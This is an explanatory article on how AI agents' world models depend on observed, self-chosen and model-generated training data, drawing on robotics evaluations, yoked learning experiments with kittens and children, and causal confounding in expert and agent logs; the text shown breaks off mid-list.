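# Self-generated and observed experience in how AI agents learn about the world

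## World models and the sources of their training data

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned predictor of what happens next, given a situation and an action. The idea comes from control engineering and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. A robot can use a world model to compare several movements before making any of them, and a software agent can use one to predict what a command will do to a file. Engineers train world models on video of people, logs of skilled operators, a machine's own attempts and, more recently, text and video generated by other models. AI agents increasingly train on records of their own behaviour, as the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton urged in 2025. Researchers disagree about whether such records give an agent a better or worse world model than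 data it merely observes, and the answer depends a good deal on which records count as the agent's own.

An *agent* is a program that takes actions. Its *environment* is whatever those actions affect: a kitchen, a web browser, a video game. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent picks its actions. Run a policy once, write down each situation, each action and what followed, and you have a *rollout*. If the environment is in state s and the agent takes action a, the environment moves to a new state s′, often with some chance involved, so a world model takes the form of a conditional probability:

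p(s′ | s, a)

Given a closed drawer and a tug on its handle, a world model might assign a probability of 0.9 to "open" and 0.1 to "still shut". Agents seldom see the whole state, so *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes the model in practice as p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), where o is an observation, such as a camera image, h is the history of observations and actions so far, and a is the current action. To predict further ahead, the model uses its own prediction as the next starting point.

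The term "world model" is also used more loosely. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count at least six kinds of object called world models, including video generators that take no action as input. The stricter sense is the one that matters for an agent, because choosing an action means comparing the futures that different actions would lead to.

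### Where the model sits

Some world models are separate simulators that an agent queries before it acts. Others are knowledge inside a policy or a language model. Zhu explains how the second kind can arise from ordinary text prediction. A language model is trained to continue a rollout written as one long string of alternating observations and actions. It learns a policy by predicting the actions and learns p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) by predicting the observations. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, an agent repairing a mail server correctly predicted in its reasoning that changing the routing table would not be enough, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it consults the table.

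A policy can even hold a world model that nobody trained it to have. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that accepts goals made of up to n sub-goals in order, and that reaches each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the probability of the best possible agent. They put either-or goals to the agent and look at which branch its action favours. The choice reveals which branch has the better odds, and a series of such choices yields an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error no larger than

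√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.14 for goals of depth 11 and 0.045 for goals of depth 101. The proof assumes a finite, unchanging environment that the agent sees in full. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its policy contains no useful information about the transition probabilities. So one cannot tell from an agent's architecture alone whether it has a world model, and the records that train a policy may also train a world model.

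### Three questions to ask of a record

Training data differ in who chose the actions, what supplied the outcomes, and how closely the record resembles what the learner will itself do. A learner that chooses its own actions can test a guess, whereas someone else's choices may have depended on things the record leaves out. Only an environment can return a result that no model predicted, because a model returns its own predictions. For an agent that will work in a computer terminal or a hand-written simulator, that program is the environment. Data that the current policy gathered are *on-policy*. The more the training situations differ from those the agent later meets, the larger the *distribution shift*. A dataset's *coverage* is how much of the range of situations and actions it contains.

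| Kind of data | Who chose the action? | Who supplied the outcome? | Does it resemble what the learner will do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive video | Someone else, usually with no record of the action | The environment | Loosely: other bodies, other aims |
| Demonstrations | A skilled person or program | The environment | Along the successful path only |
| Another agent's rollouts | The other agent | The environment | As far as the two policies and bodies are alike |
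| The agent's own interaction | The learner | The environment | Yes, until the policy changes |
| Imagined rollouts | Usually the learner's policy | A world model | In the actions; in the outcomes only where the model is right |
| Text a model wrote | A model, if the text describes actions at all | The same model | It varies, and the text alone does not show it |

Passive video, demonstrations and another agent's rollouts are *observed data*, because the learner did not cause the events. The agent's own interaction is *chosen experience*. Imagined rollouts and model-written text are *model-generated data*. People use "self-generated" for both chosen experience and a model's own output, although of the two, only chosen experience provides new information from the environment.

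Suppose a robot has to learn about a kitchen drawer with a catch. The drawer slides out 30 cm if the gripper lifts the handle slightly and then pulls, but it stays shut if the gripper pulls straight.

A thousand clips of people in kitchens show hands going to handles and drawers sliding out. From these a model can learn that drawers move along one axis and have things in them, which is worth knowing. But fingers hide the small lift, and no clip includes a motor command. A predictor that never receives the action can only average over what people did:

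p(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

Here π(a | s) is how often the people in the videos took action a in state s. If they lifted the handle 95 times in 100, the model predicts an open drawer with probability 0.95, whatever the robot is about to do.

Demonstrations include the operator's commands, but these may not help the model. Suppose an operator steers the arm through 200 clean openings, each a lift and then a pull. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, point out that when the action hardly varies in a given state, a model can fit the data by ignoring the action and learning the average described above. They found that a model trained on rollouts of an agent pushing a block did badly when the task was to avoid the block, though the movements were familiar. Robot video models trained mostly on successes also tend to predict success. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), the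 instruction specified a failed attempt to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a convincing video of a successful lift.

A second robot has tried the same drawer several hundred times and failed often. Its rollouts include the straight pulls that the operator never made. But some of its attempts failed because its fingers slipped, and the learner's fingers grip better. The log shows a pull and a shut drawer whether or not the fingers slipped, so unless it also records grip force, the learner may draw the wrong conclusion from the failures.

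The robot then tries the drawer itself, and finds that it rattles when pulled straight but opens if the handle is lifted first. Trying both actions from the same starting position isolates the effect of the lift, which none of the clips or demonstrations did. This advantage depends on what the robot happens to try. If it lifts the handle on its first attempt, succeeds, and keeps doing so, its log will be much like the operator's.

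After gathering some experience, the robot can run its policy in its world model instead of on the real drawer. This saves time and wear and may improve the policy considerably, but it cannot correct the model. If the model wrongly gives a straight pull a 0.9 chance of success, about 900 of 1,000 imagined pulls will open the drawer, and the robot will have a large dataset that consistently repeats the model's error.

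Last, a language model writes, "Grip the handle and pull; if it sticks, lift and try again." The advice is good, presumably because people have written similar things about similar drawers, and it would help a robot that had never encountered a catch. But nobody has tried it on this drawer, and repeated training on such text risks *model collapse*, a loss of accuracy and variety. If someone follows the advice and records the result, the outcome again comes from the environment. Such a check from outside the model, whether a test suite or a physical trial, is called a *verifier*.

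### Measuring a world model

To say that one kind of data gives a "better" world model than another, one needs a measure, and there are several in use.

*One-step error* is the gap between the predicted next state and the real one. It is cheap to compute, and most models train on some form of it. *Error over long rollouts* lets the model run on its own predictions for H steps under a fixed list of actions and averages the gap:

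(1/H) Σₜ ‖ŝₜ − sₜ‖²

where ŝₜ is the predicted and sₜ the real state at step t. Small mistakes can compound here, so the two measures may disagree. In *Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026), a study of vehicle control on different terrains, the one-step error kept falling through training but tracked rollout quality poorly, and the researchers picked their model by its error over ten seconds instead. The test gets harder again if a policy chooses its actions from the model's predictions as it goes; Yu and colleagues observe that many models look strong on recorded actions and degrade sharply in this closed loop.

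*Action sensitivity* is how accurately a model's predictions change when the action changes. To measure it, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, start the environment twice from the same state, alter the action slightly the second time, and call the true difference in outcome Δ. The model's predicted difference is Δ̂, and the score is ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that ignores the action scores 1 because it predicts no difference. They trained one model on expert rollouts and another on the same expert's behaviour with random noise added to the actions. The two models had similar errors in the predicted state, but the one trained on noisy data had about 16% better action sensitivity on a pushing task and about 48% better on inserting a peg. The evidence comes from two simulated tasks, and the method needs exact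 resets, which are not possible in a real kitchen.

Researchers can also test a model's *accuracy on other agents' behaviour*. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) reports that a model of a legged robot, fitted to data from one finished policy, predicted stable walking for another policy that collapsed at once in the full simulator. A broader test compares predicted and real success rates across many policies. For the robot video model *ProWorld* (2026), the correlation over 12 policy-task pairs was 0.95, against 0.33 and 0.67 for two other models. However, predictions can be biased even when the correlation is high. Before the training data included failures, the correlation was already 0.93, but the fitted line put the predicted success rate at about 18% for a policy that never succeeds. Adding failure data lowered this to about 11%.

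The most practical measure of a world model is how often plans made with it succeed. The agent proposes several action sequences, simulates each with the model, and carries out the one that does best in simulation. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested video models this way and found that good-looking predictions did not guarantee success, and that responding correctly to the agent's controls mattered more.

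The drawer example shows how easily these measures can rank two models differently. A test log might contain 100 attempts, 99 with the lift and one without. Model A ignores the action and always predicts 30 cm. Model B predicts 26 cm with the lift and 4 cm without it.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average one-step error | 0.3 cm | 4 cm |
| Action sensitivity score (0 is best) | 1 | 0.27 |

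A's one-step error is less than a tenth of B's. But a planner can't use A to work out how to open the drawer, because A predicts the same result for every action. A planner using B chooses the lift, despite B's larger error. If the test log had as many straight pulls as lifts, A's average error would be 15 cm. A scores well because the test data has the same gap as the training data.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, produced a similar reversal under controlled conditions. Their agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid, where half of the state variables are irrelevant to the task. They compared two models whose total rollout errors were within 1% of each other. Plans made with the model whose errors were in the irrelevant variables worked 97% of the time, compared with 37% for the model whose errors were mostly in variables such as the positions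 of the agent and key. The experimenters knew which variables mattered because they had designed the task. Their attempt to estimate this from a learned model did not work well, so the lesson is hard to apply in practice.

Measuring success alone is not enough to judge a world model, because success also depends on the planner, the reward signal and the policy's habits, as Yu and colleagues stress. Success can even rise while the world model gets worse. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained a language agent on household tasks in a text environment and rewarded it for predicting the next observation. In a control run, they replaced the correct observations with real ones from unrelated steps.

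| Training | Tasks solved at first attempt | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 45.8% |
| Correct observations | 37.3% | 57.0% |
| Mismatched observations | 34.6% | 27.3% |
| Coin-flip reward | 30.4% | 52.8% |

Training on mismatched observations produced nine-tenths of the improvement in success but made prediction much worse. The trained agents considered more alternative actions and spent far fewer steps in loops, neither of which requires knowing more about the environment.

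A robot model can also have a high success rate while being nearly useless as a predictor, because a robot that reliably performs one good movement has little need to know what bad ones would do. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined a released robot model that completed 98.4% of its tasks. Across all pairs of a successful and a failing action sequence, the model predicted a higher value for the successful one 49.7% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Further training on altered actions and the outcomes of executing them raised this to 74.3%, while task success fell to 94.8%.

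This does not conflict with the proof by Richens and colleagues, which concerns agents that succeed at a wide range of goals, many steps deep. Success that broad is real evidence of a world model, much stronger than a higher score on a single benchmark. An experiment that compares two kinds of training data therefore needs to test predictions too, including predictions about actions that are rare in the data.

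## What children and animals learn by acting rather than watching

Psychologists have long asked whether a child or an animal learns more by acting than by watching. The two are hard to compare because a learner that moves about usually sees different things from one that sits still, so either the moving or the seeing could explain a difference in what they learn. To separate the two, the *yoked design* pairs learners. One acts, and the experimenter gives the other, the *yoked control*, exactly the experience that the first one's choices produce.

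### Kittens on a carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known yoked experiment in 1963. It used ten pairs of kittens, most of them raised in the dark until the experiment began. Each pair spent three hours a day in a lit, round chamber with a beam that turned on a central pivot. One kitten, in a harness at one end of the beam, could walk. The other rode in a basket at the opposite end, and a linkage moved it as the first kitten moved, so both saw much the same moving patterns.

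Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a *visual cliff*, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath it on one side and far below it on the other. An animal that sees depth steps down on the shallow side. The walkers did so, but the passengers showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. The walkers also stretched out their paws when lowered towards a surface and blinked at an approaching object, while the passengers did neither. Held and Hein concluded that an animal needs to make its own movements to develop visually guided behaviour.

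In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague tested whether the passengers had failed because they were timid or listless rather than because they saw poorly. They gave a single kitten both kinds of experience, leaving one eye uncovered while it walked and the other while it rode. The kitten later passed the cliff test with the walking eye and failed it with the riding eye, whereas a timid or listless kitten should have failed with both.

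Held's experiments on people gave a similar result. His volunteers wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side, and they learned to correct for the shift if they walked about but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. In 1964 Held and a colleague let the volunteers drive the wheelchair themselves, but they still did not adapt, even though they now decided where to go. On Held's account, they lacked the pairing of particular commands to the legs with particular changes in the view.

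Other laboratories had trouble repeating these results. Several found that people adapted to prisms about as well when someone else moved them, and a few found adaptation in people who did not move at all. The kitten experiment proved especially hard to repeat. By the late 1970s most researchers had settled on a weaker claim than Held's, that moving oneself helps but is not necessary. In 1988 Richard Walk and his colleagues raised kittens that could not walk around. Some watched toy cars race round a track, and others could start a go-cart by lifting their heads. These kittens could later tell the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to interest them could not. Perhaps the kittens carried on the carousel had stopped paying attention.

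Another reason for caution is that the carousel can't show whether *choosing* an action matters when both learners know what the action was. The passenger saw the scene change but received no signal from the legs that were changing it. In terms of the world model p(s′ | s, a), it had s and s′ without a, much like a robot that learns from passive video, while the walker had all three. The experiment therefore compares records that contain the action with records that leave it out. Testing whether choice matters requires watchers who can see what the other learner did.

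### Why it should make no difference

On the standard theory of rational learning, such a watcher should lose nothing. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis and revises it as evidence comes in. Let h be a hypothesis, a the test that someone carried out and o the outcome. Then

p(h | a, o) ∝ p(o | a, h) p(a | h) p(h)

If whoever chose the test knew no more than the learner about which hypothesis is true, then p(a | h), the probability of choosing test a if hypothesis h is true, is the same for every h and cancels out. The remaining term depends on the test and its outcome, not on who chose the test.

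Take a child who wonders what determines how much water an object pushes aside when it is fully submerged. She gives the object's weight a probability of 0.7, its size 0.2 and its material 0.1. Someone submerges a small lead ball and a large polystyrene one, and the large one displaces more. Suppose this outcome has a probability of 0.9 if size is what counts and 0.1 if weight or material is. The probability of the size theory rises to

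(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

whether the child picked the balls or a stranger did. If a teacher picked them, she might do better still. A teacher knows the answer, so p(a | h) is no longer the same for every h and the choice of balls is itself a clue. Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Do it yourself*, state the puzzle that follows. From a rational point of view, watching should be as good as acting, and watching an expert may be better, yet people often learn more when they act.

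When people learn more by acting than by watching, it may be because they get better evidence, or evidence that suits their own hypotheses. They may also pay more attention, perhaps because they feel in charge.

### Deciding which button to press

In *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004), people worked out a chain of causes either by setting its parts themselves or by observing it. Those who intervened picked the right causal model more often, and further experiments ruled out extra information as the explanation.

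Two years later David Sobel and Tamar Kushnir examined what the decision itself contributes. They showed students four coloured lights on a computer screen, some of which set off others through hidden sensors that worked 80% of the time. The students could switch on any light with a button, and they could put a bucket over a light to take it out of the system. If red sets off blue and blue sets off yellow, pressing red may turn on all three, but that can also happen if red sets off yellow directly. With the bucket, a student can tell the two apart by covering blue, pressing red and seeing whether yellow ever comes on.

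Each student made at least 25 presses per wiring, stopped when satisfied, and answered 12 yes-or-no questions about which lights had sensors for which others. A yoked partner watched a cartoon scientist make the same presses with the same results. In a second experiment, the partners pressed the buttons themselves, but only as the screen instructed. In a third, students made no choices and watched the same 40 presses in either a random order or a sensible one, which showed each light alone first and then the presses that distinguished between the remaining possibilities.

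| Experiment | Condition | Wirings with all 12 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chose the presses | 54% |
| 1 | Watched the same presses | 29% |
| 2 | Chose the presses | 49% |
| 2 | Made the same presses on instruction | 20% |
| 3 | Watched in a sensible order | 85% |
| 3 | Watched in a random order | 60% |

The second experiment is evidence against the idea that handling things is what helps, since the students who followed instructions handled the buttons just as much. Sobel and Kushnir also counted how many of the presses were informative, such as covering blue before pressing red. In the first experiment, choosers who made a larger share of these presses scored higher on three of the four wirings. Watchers showed no such relation, and apparently did not recognise the decisive evidence when it was on the screen.

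The third experiment suggests that watching works rather well when the order of the tests lets a watcher follow the reasoning behind them. An orderly sequence is also easier to remember, although the students were free to take notes. The high scores are also partly due to the experiment's design, because every student saw all the presses needed to work out the wiring. The other two experiments didn't guarantee this.

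Yoking is not perfectly fair even when both partners see the same thing, because the session ends when the chooser has understood, whether or not her partner has. This probably does not explain the gap, since Lagnado and Sloman also found one when the number of trials was fixed. However, they found no difference between people who chose their interventions and people who were told which ones to make. Both groups answered correctly less than 20% of the time, and Sobel and Kushnir suspect that the task was too hard to reveal a difference.

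### Better evidence, or evidence that fits

Researchers can use a simpler task to separate the quality of the evidence from its fit to the learner. Markant and Gureckis had people learn to sort objects into two categories in *Is it better to select or to receive?* (2014), and MacDonald and Frank repeated the experiment online in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?* (2016). Their participants saw drawings of television antennas that varied in size and angle, and each antenna received one of two channels. In the easier version, the channel depended on whether a single dimension, such as size, was above or below a cut-off. Active learners designed antennas and saw which channel each one received, while passive learners saw antennas that a computer had drawn at random.

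A learner who chooses well has an advantage here. Suppose the cut-off is somewhere on a scale from 1 to 600. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range halves it each time, so eight tests narrow it to a little over 2 units. Eight tests at random points leave a range of about 120 units on average. People are not that systematic, but MacDonald and Frank found that the active learners were more accurate by 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original study. Active learners who designed antennas nearer to the cut-off also did better on the test.

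Better evidence cannot fully explain why active learners do better, though. In a further experiment, MacDonald and Frank gave yoked learners the antennas that active learners had designed, and the yoked learners still did worse.

Markant and Gureckis attribute this to a *hypothesis-dependent sampling bias*, meaning that people collect evidence that bears on the hypothesis they hold at the time. Suppose one learner suspects a cut-off at size 300 and designs antennas just above and below it. Her yoked partner suspects that the angle matters. The angle hardly changes across her antennas, so he learns little from them about where a cut-off in angle might be. By the time he gives up on angle, the useful examples may have gone by. An ideal Bayesian learner avoids this problem because it considers every possible cut-off and can make some use of every antenna. The puzzle largely disappears if people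 keep only one or two hypotheses in mind, because the same evidence is then more useful to the person whose hypothesis it tests.

If this is right, choosing should help less when the correct rule is one people would not think of, but the evidence for this is mixed. Markant and Gureckis tested a harder rule that combined size and angle, and found no advantage for active learners. MacDonald and Frank found an advantage with the harder rule, although it looked smaller than with the easy one.

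Acting rather than watching may also improve memory. Gureckis and Markant (2012) suggest in their review, *Self-Directed Learning*, that people who control their own study can concentrate on what they do not yet know. In *Age-related impairments in active learning and strategic visual exploration*, Brandstatt and Voss (2014) showed people grids of 25 pictures through a small window that revealed one picture at a time. Participants either moved the window with a mouse or watched a replay of someone else's movements. Later, younger adults confidently recognised 67% of the pictures from grids they had explored and 48% of those from replays. For adults over 60, the figures were 72% and 52%. Control also improved memory for where the pictures had been, but only in the younger group.

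The younger adults more often went back to pictures they had just left. In earlier experiments from the same line of research, these second looks helped the people who made them but not those who watched a replay of the same movements. A second look is presumably most useful when the memory of the first is about to fade, and a replay of someone else's movements will seldom return to a picture at the right moment for the viewer.

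### Making the prediction oneself

Brod and colleagues tried to remove both of these advantages and see whether any benefit remained. They tested children aged 5 to 7 at a German science museum. Most children of that age believe that heavier objects, or objects of certain materials, displace more water. Of 138 children, they excluded 27 who already knew the right answer, 15 who did not finish and one whose data were lost, leaving 95.

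On each of 34 trials, a child saw two balls of varying size and material and then learned which displaced more water. All the children saw the same pairs in the same order, so nobody could choose better evidence. The 49 children in the active group predicted each result before learning it. The other 46 saw another child's prediction and pressed the same button to confirm they had seen it.

In an ordinary yoked design, a child watches another child's predictions, which may make no sense to her, and she may spend her time wondering about them. Brod and colleagues instead simulated the other child. They used a short pretest to estimate how strongly each child believed that size, weight, material or nothing in particular mattered, and matched her to one of six profiles. She then saw the predictions of a Bayesian learner that began with that profile's beliefs and revised them after every trial.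 These predictions agreed 94.6% of the time with those of a simulation fitted to the child individually.

| Average score (maximum 1) | Made own predictions | Watched matched predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| After learning | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Transfer to new tasks | 0.75 | 0.67 |

For the transfer test, the children compared everyday objects such as a stone and a beach ball, marked how high the water would rise in a glass, and explained what determines displacement. The active group did better overall, but the evidence is not strong. Brod and colleagues had registered in advance their prediction that the active group would do better, so they used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The one-tailed p-value for transfer was 0.040, but a two-tailed test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Of the three parts,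 only the object comparison showed a significant difference by itself.

The scores right after learning differ more clearly (one-tailed p = 0.015), but the active group also started slightly ahead. It gained 0.46 and the watchers gained 0.40, and the interaction between group and time, which tests whether one group improved more than the other, was not significant (p = 0.405). Both groups were near the top of the scale by then, which could have hidden a real difference in learning.

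Brod and colleagues favour the explanation that predicting gave the children a sense of agency. The active children agreed more strongly with statements such as "I had the say in the tasks", with an average rating of 4.21 out of 5 against 3.71, although they did not report higher motivation. Children who felt more in charge scored a little higher right after learning (a correlation of 0.23), but their transfer scores were not reliably higher (0.12). This is weak evidence for the explanation, because transfer is the better test of understanding.

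Brod and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, in which a child who has to answer must work out what her theory implies and then compare that with the result, while a watcher can skip both steps. The simulation may also have matched the watchers less closely than it sounds. When tested against the active group's real predictions, it got 80.4% of them right. About one time in five, then, a watcher may have seen a prediction she would not have made herself, so the comparison may not fully control for how well the evidence fit the learner.

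### When choosing did not help

Results differ for younger children. Ackermann, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Word learning from a tablet app*, tested 130 German-speaking children aged from about two to almost four. An active child saw two unfamiliar objects on a tablet and tapped one to hear its name, and did this four times. A passive child of about the same age, yoked to the active child, saw the same objects and heard the same names with the same timing. When the children then had to tap the named object out of two, the passive group was more accurate. In the fitted statistical model, a typical child's accuracy was roughly 79% in the passive group and 74% in the active group. With four objects to pick from, the groups did equally well.

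Some of the active children may have learned the words but kept tapping whatever they liked during the test, as they had in the first part of the session. A second experiment, with 32 Malay-speaking children, supports this explanation. The researchers used the tablet's camera to record where the children looked when they heard a name, and on that measure they found no difference between the groups during the two-object test. While the names were being taught, though, the passive children looked longer at the named object, so having a choice had not improved the children's attention.

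In *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants' Novel Word Learning*, Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested 75 infants aged 20 to 23 months with an eye tracker, so no tapping was needed. In one group of 25, infants who looked at one of four unfamiliar objects for 0.7 seconds heard its name. A second group received sequences produced by infants in the first, and a third received a random sequence. The researchers then measured how much infants' gaze shifted towards an object when a voice named it. The shift was 0.085 of looking time for the infants who chose, 0.098 for those given their sequences and 0.080 for the random group.

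A non-significant difference does not show that there is no difference, so Bazhydai and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about 8 times as likely if the conditions did not differ as if they did. The researchers had set 10 as their threshold for firm evidence in advance, and they reached their maximum sample without crossing it. This is moderately good evidence against a sizeable benefit, but the study could have missed a small one. It is also debatable whether a glance of 0.7 seconds amounts to a choice.

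One reason to expect choice to help less in these tasks than in Sobel and Kushnir's is that an object's name is arbitrary, so hearing it once tells a child about as much whichever object she picks first. The infants heard seven or eight namings, usually spread over three or four objects. The researchers counted only the test trials for objects whose names an infant had heard, so never choosing one of the objects did not lower an infant's score. When the task is to work out hidden wiring, a child who chooses poorly may never make the press that would show how it is wired. The difference between the tasks is not clean, though, because an earlier study found that three- to five-year-olds did benefit from choosing the order in which a tablet named 15 toys, but only in the easier parts of the test.

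Letting learners choose their own evidence can also work badly when they do not know how to choose it. MacDonald and Frank point to a 2004 study by David Klahr and Milena Nigam, in which primary-school children were poor at discovering how to run a well-controlled experiment. Brod and colleagues note that in classroom studies, children often gain more from explicit instruction than from hands-on experiments, but add that the instructed children may simply have received more relevant evidence. If so, acting could still have a benefit, but that would be little help to a learner experimenting without guidance.

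MacDonald and Frank tested whether watching first improves people's choices. Some participants saw a block of random antennas and then designed their own, while others did this in the opposite order. Those who watched first improved more from the first block to the second. They also designed more informative antennas, about 22 units closer to the true boundary on the 600-unit scale. This advantage was smaller with the harder rule. Designing some antennas was better than designing none, but people chose better tests when they already had some idea of what to test.

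### The data without the child

Acting changes both the data a child receives and the child who learns from it, and these effects are hard to separate in a living child. Researchers can study the data separately by training a neural network on what a child saw. In *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning*, Bambach, Crandall and colleagues (2018) put head cameras and eye trackers on toddlers and their parents as they played with toys together. They then trained image-recognition networks on the two sets of views. The networks trained on the toddlers' views recognised the toys better. Toddlers hold things close to their faces, so the toys often filled their view, and they also saw the toys from more of the rare angles.

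Here the gain cannot come from motivation or a sense of agency, and the network did not choose what it saw. The toddlers had produced a better dataset that another learner could use. They did so partly because their arms are short, so good coverage need not come from clever choices.

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Given a word and four images from the recordings, the network picked the right image about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. This fits with the finding that the infants learned names equally well whether or not they chose them. But the test only covered naming, and a network can match the word "ball" to a picture without being able to predict what happens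 if someone pushes the ball.

Some of the human results have no obvious counterpart in machines. A network trained by prediction has to make a prediction for every example, whoever chose it, whereas Brod's watchers could see an answer without working one out. A network also does not get bored when it has no control over what it sees. But it might learn less well from examples chosen by another learner, as people do, because it does not keep every hypothesis in play as an ideal Bayesian learner does, and what it can take from an example depends on what it has learned so far. Researchers have tested this possibility by yoking artificial agents to one another.

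That children can learn from watching does not show that a machine could do so if it had never acted. A five-year-old who watches balls go under water has spent years pushing, dropping and splashing things, and she can draw on that experience to interpret what she sees. The head-camera recordings do not settle the question either, because they captured what the child saw but not the commands to her muscles. The network therefore had much the same data as the kitten that rode.

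## What watching can and cannot reveal about cause and effect

A record can mislead a watcher even if it includes every action. According to the standard theory of learning, a watcher loses nothing by not choosing the actions itself, as long as whoever chose them knew no more than the watcher does. But experts usually know more, and the record leaves out much of what they know. A learner that assumes the record includes everything the expert knew can become certain of something false, and a longer record will not correct the error.

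### Seeing an action and setting it

People who leave hospital are healthier, on average, than people who stay. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) remark in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* that a model trained on hospital records could therefore predict that leaving makes patients healthy. But doctors discharge patients because they have recovered, so sending the remaining patients home would not cure them.

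In *Causality* (2009), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sets out his notation for the difference. The ordinary conditional probability p(outcome | action) is how often the outcome occurs in cases where the action happened. p(outcome | do(action)) is how often it would occur if someone set the action from outside, regardless of what normally determines it. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe these as seeing and doing, the lower two levels of a hierarchy. The top level is imagining what would have happened in a past case if the action had been different. An agent that plans with a world model p(s′ | s, a) needs the model to predict correctly what follows from doing, since the agent will set the actions itself.

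Suppose a door has a red button and a green one, and before each round a fair coin decides which of them opens it. An expert sees the coin and always presses the correct button. After 1,000 rounds the log has about 500 presses of each, and the door opened every time:

p(open | red) = 1

A learner who can't see the coin and presses red will get in half the time:

p(open | do(red)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

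If c is the coin, a the button and o the outcome, the two quantities are

p(o | a) = Σ_c p(o | c, a) p(c | a)

p(o | do(a)) = Σ_c p(o | c, a) p(c)

They differ only in how they weight the coin's two outcomes. The expert pressed red only when the coin had picked red, so p(c | a) puts all the weight on the case where red works. When the learner presses red, the coin is just as likely to have picked green.

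Adding a million more rounds to the expert's log would only strengthen the wrong conclusion. If the learner, or any other agent that can't see the coin, pressed the buttons itself, its success rate would be close to 0.5 after a few dozen presses, because its choices couldn't depend on the coin. A log can mislead when the agent choosing the buttons knew something the log leaves out, whoever that agent is. Adding the coin to the expert's log would show how the expert's choices depend on it, but the learner would still have to guess what the wrong button does, because the expert never pressed it.

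### When an agent's own log misleads it

An agent's own log has the same flaw if the agent observed something that its world model does not receive as input. This can easily happen because predicting a full camera image at every step takes a lot of computation, so some models skip the images and predict the reward directly from a starting point and a list of actions.

Rezende and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that walks into a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal chance. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. The agent can see which bear it has met. Suppose it hugs 95% of the teddies and 5% of the grizzlies. Then 95% of its hugs were of teddies, and a model that receives only the actions "forest, hug" will predict a reward of

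0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5) ≈ 0.93

Hugging whichever bear turns up actually earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 on average. If the agent could also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, relying on the model would lead it into the forest, where even the best policy earns only 0.5. This error occurs even though the log contains only chosen experience.

The remedy is to record what drove the choice, call it z, and average over it at its natural frequency:

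p(o | do(a)) = Σ_z p(z) p(o | z, a)

Pearl's term for this is *back-door adjustment*. Rezende and colleagues show that z can be anything the policy computes between seeing and acting, such as the probability it assigns to a hug, so the adjustment doesn't require an image of the bear. In the example, that probability is 0.95 half the time and 0.05 the other half. Hugs earned 1 when the probability was 0.95 and −0.5 when it was 0.05, so the average is 0.25, the correct value. The formula works only if the agent sometimes took the action at every value of z, so it would fail for an agent that had never hugged a grizzly.

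A learner's own log is therefore free of this error only if it records every influence on the choice that also affects the outcome. A software agent can meet this condition more easily than a person can, because engineers can save any number that the policy computes. Outside influences on the action are harder to record. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives the example of airline staff who set a profit margin without knowing some of the operating costs that also affect the final price. A log of final prices mixes their decisions with those costs. A robot's log has the same problem if it records how the arm moved but not the command, because a worn joint can change both the movement and its result.

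### Delusions in sequence models

A language model or other sequence model that has learned to continue an expert's rollouts can serve as a policy, by sampling the expert's probable next action and carrying it out. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why this can fail when the expert acted on a hidden fact. They use a puzzle with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, which has the same structure as the two buttons. With the buttons, the failure goes like this:

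1. The model trains on thousands of the expert's rounds, which don't include the coin. It learns that red and green presses are equally common.
2. It samples an action, say red, and presses the red button.
3. The word "red" joins the history from which the model predicts the next item. Nothing marks it as the model's own choice.
4. In every training round with a red press, the coin had picked red. The model in effect concludes that p(coin = red | red) = 1.
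5. It predicts that the door will open with probability 1. It would have been just as certain after sampling green.

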